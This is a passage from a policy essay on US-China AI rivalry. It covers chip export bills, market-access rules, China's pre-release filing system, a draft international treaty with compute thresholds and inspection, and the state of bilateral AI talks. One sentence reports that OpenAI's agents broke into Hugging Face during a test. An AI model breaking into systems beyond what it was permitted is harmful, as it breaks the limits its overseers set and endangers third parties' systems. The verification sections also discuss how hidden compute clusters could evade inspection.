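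A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing to companies based in China, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Until then, a Chinese developer could rent restricted chips abroad that it could not legally import.

Congress is close to going further. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, his was the last approval the bills needed.

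- **AI OVERWATCH Act.** It would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. As introduced, it would also have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences.
- **Chip Security Act.** Commerce would require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a means of tracking their location or checking inventories.
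- **MATCH Act.** It would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. American officials would negotiate with allies first and then impose the controls on foreign companies.

Eastland reports that the chip ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an earlier revision as permanent. Negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures have a much better chance of passing than any of the bills on reviewing models.

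Trump made the usual argument against chip controls on 20 November, saying that China makes chips too and that if Americans won't sell it chips, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent said the same day that China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If he is right, controls can hold Chinese developers back for years, though they may also speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that eventually makes the controls useless.

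Smuggling also weakens export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and its earlier bans on exporting critical minerals showed how it might retaliate.

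### Binding foreign firms through the market

A country can set conditions for any company that wants to sell there. The EU's AI Act covers any developer, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, so a Chinese company that sells in Europe has the same duties as an American one. Congress could similarly require a review of every sufficiently capable model offered to American customers. American developers would then not lose customers at home to Chinese competitors that had skipped the review.

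The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a stricter measure in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), upholding a law that banned the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Proposals for AI models have so far been narrower. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reports. Private companies could still use the models without review.

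Market rules are weakest against open-weight models. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights. A law could forbid cloud companies from hosting unreviewed models, which would discourage most businesses from using them, but a criminal could still run one on rented or stolen machines.

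Controlling market access also gives a government no influence over what a Chinese laboratory does internally or supplies to the Chinese military. Market rules therefore answer the commercial part of the objection fairly well but barely address the military part. American developers would still face unreviewed competitors in countries without a similar rule, such as Brazil or Indonesia.

### China's pre-release rules

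The objection often assumes that Chinese developers are free to release whatever they like, but China already requires a check before release that the United States does not. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The process works roughly as follows:

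1. The company checks its training data and tests the model's answers against a national standard that lists 31 risks.
2. It draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.
3. The company files the results with the regulator's provincial office, which can test the model itself.
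4. The national regulator decides whether to accept the filing and publishes a list of the services it has accepted.

The rules call this a filing, but in practice it is close to a licence, because a company cannot lawfully launch the service to the Chinese public without completing it. Although the process can take months, Chinese developers have still stayed within several months of American ones, which is some evidence that a check before release need not ruin a country's industry.

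This evidence is limited because the Chinese system tests for different dangers. The first group of risks in the standard concerns political content, such as calls to overthrow the state, and others concern discrimination, privacy and business secrets. A model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into foreign computer networks. The rules also exempt companies that don't offer their model to the public in China, such as those that use it only internally or sell it only abroad. A voluntary framework from September 2025 does discuss loss of control and help with weapons.

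China therefore has officials who can hold back a model, and companies used to dealing with them. If Beijing decided that models with a certain hacking ability were too dangerous to release, it could probably enforce that decision faster than Washington could. That would be a political decision, and the existing rules give little indication of whether Beijing would want to make it.

### Whether China is racing at all

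Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the AI race between the United States and China is partly a product of American rhetoric. He finds little evidence that the Chinese state has been racing to build superintelligence. Its plans have focused more on spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services. He says American companies and officials have used the race to argue against regulation and for more support. He considers this talk dangerous because it can bring about the race it describes. If Chinese leaders become convinced that the United States is trying to build a decisive weapon, they have a strong reason to try as well.

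Chinese policy since then gives him some support. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, and none for building a system more capable than humans. But companies can race without orders from the state. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's aim is artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive announced in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. A government can also keep military plans secret.

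Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh was right that the AI race between the United States and China was a fiction, it may since have become real. Both governments now treat AI as a strategic contest, and Chinese leaders have watched the United States tighten chip controls for four years. His argument gives more reason to think China might accept a limit than to think it would stop if the United States stopped alone.

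### What a mutual halt would need

If both countries stopped, the objection would largely disappear. But each would have to believe that the other had stopped. That would require an agreed limit, a count of the chips, a way to inspect them and a response to cheating.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual American threshold, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept where inspectors could monitor it. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient, because a fixed limit on computing would otherwise allow more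 capable models every year.

At the training rate used earlier, 16 H100s would need nearly five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster too small to require registration could not break the limit quickly. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about a month.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power needed | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
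| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 1 month |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites or power records would probably reveal it, whereas 1,000 chips could fit in an ordinary office building. A limit of 10^26 operations would therefore be much easier to verify than MIRI's, but it would leave far more dangerous models legal.

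The count of chips would have to begin with those already in use, and because of smuggling, neither government knows how many are in China. Domestic monitoring, such as taking snapshots of chips at work, relies on the government's ability to raid a company. Between states, the inspected government could itself be cheating, and it would also suspect the inspectors of spying.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere, describes six largely independent layers of checks on compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips and two kinds of monitoring device attached to them. The other three depend on people, such as whistleblowers, who would be protected. A cheater would have to defeat several layers at once. The report concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way without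 exposing each other's secrets, but that many of the devices do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker. The ban on efficiency research in MIRI's draft would be even harder to verify, because a few people with a whiteboard can do some of that work.

The most disputed part of the draft is its response to cheating, which allows members to go beyond sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. Such a threat against a country with nuclear weapons is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. The milder response is for the other side to resume its own work. As Fudenberg and Koh found for companies, this deters cheating only if inspectors detect it quickly, because a state that trains in secret for a year may gain a lead that nobody can close.

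Arms control shows the risk of agreements without inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. The American-Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and inspectors watched the destruction of more than 2,600 missiles. Visual inspection would work less well for AI than for missiles, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one processing customers' requests.

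Two countries could agree to something much less than a moratorium. For example, each might promise to test its own models for a few named dangers before release and tell the other that it had done so. Breaking this promise would do less damage than breaking a moratorium, so the agreement could survive with weaker inspection.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to any limits on it. Their first AI dialogue, led by Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng, took place in the United States in September 2026, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about incidents. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are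 nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one refers to AI.

The channel is meant to stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. One investor asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the text defined an incident and who would staff each end of the line.

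In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed to "joint guardrails", but he gave no details and no date for negotiating them. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. It also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

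United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. There appears to be no public confirmation that it took place or report of what it produced. Beforehand, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report and how quickly, and bring more countries into the discussion. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system, which is closer to pre-release review.

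Both ideas depend on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot warn the other about incidents it doesn't know of. The 72-hour reporting duty in the FRONTIER Act would create such a requirement in the United States. China's refusal to stop would therefore be a poor reason to reject every domestic rule, since some are needed before either country can check what the other is doing.

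A binding limit on development looks unlikely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. The two presidents will next have a chance to say what the guardrails are at the Group of 20 summit in Miami later in December.
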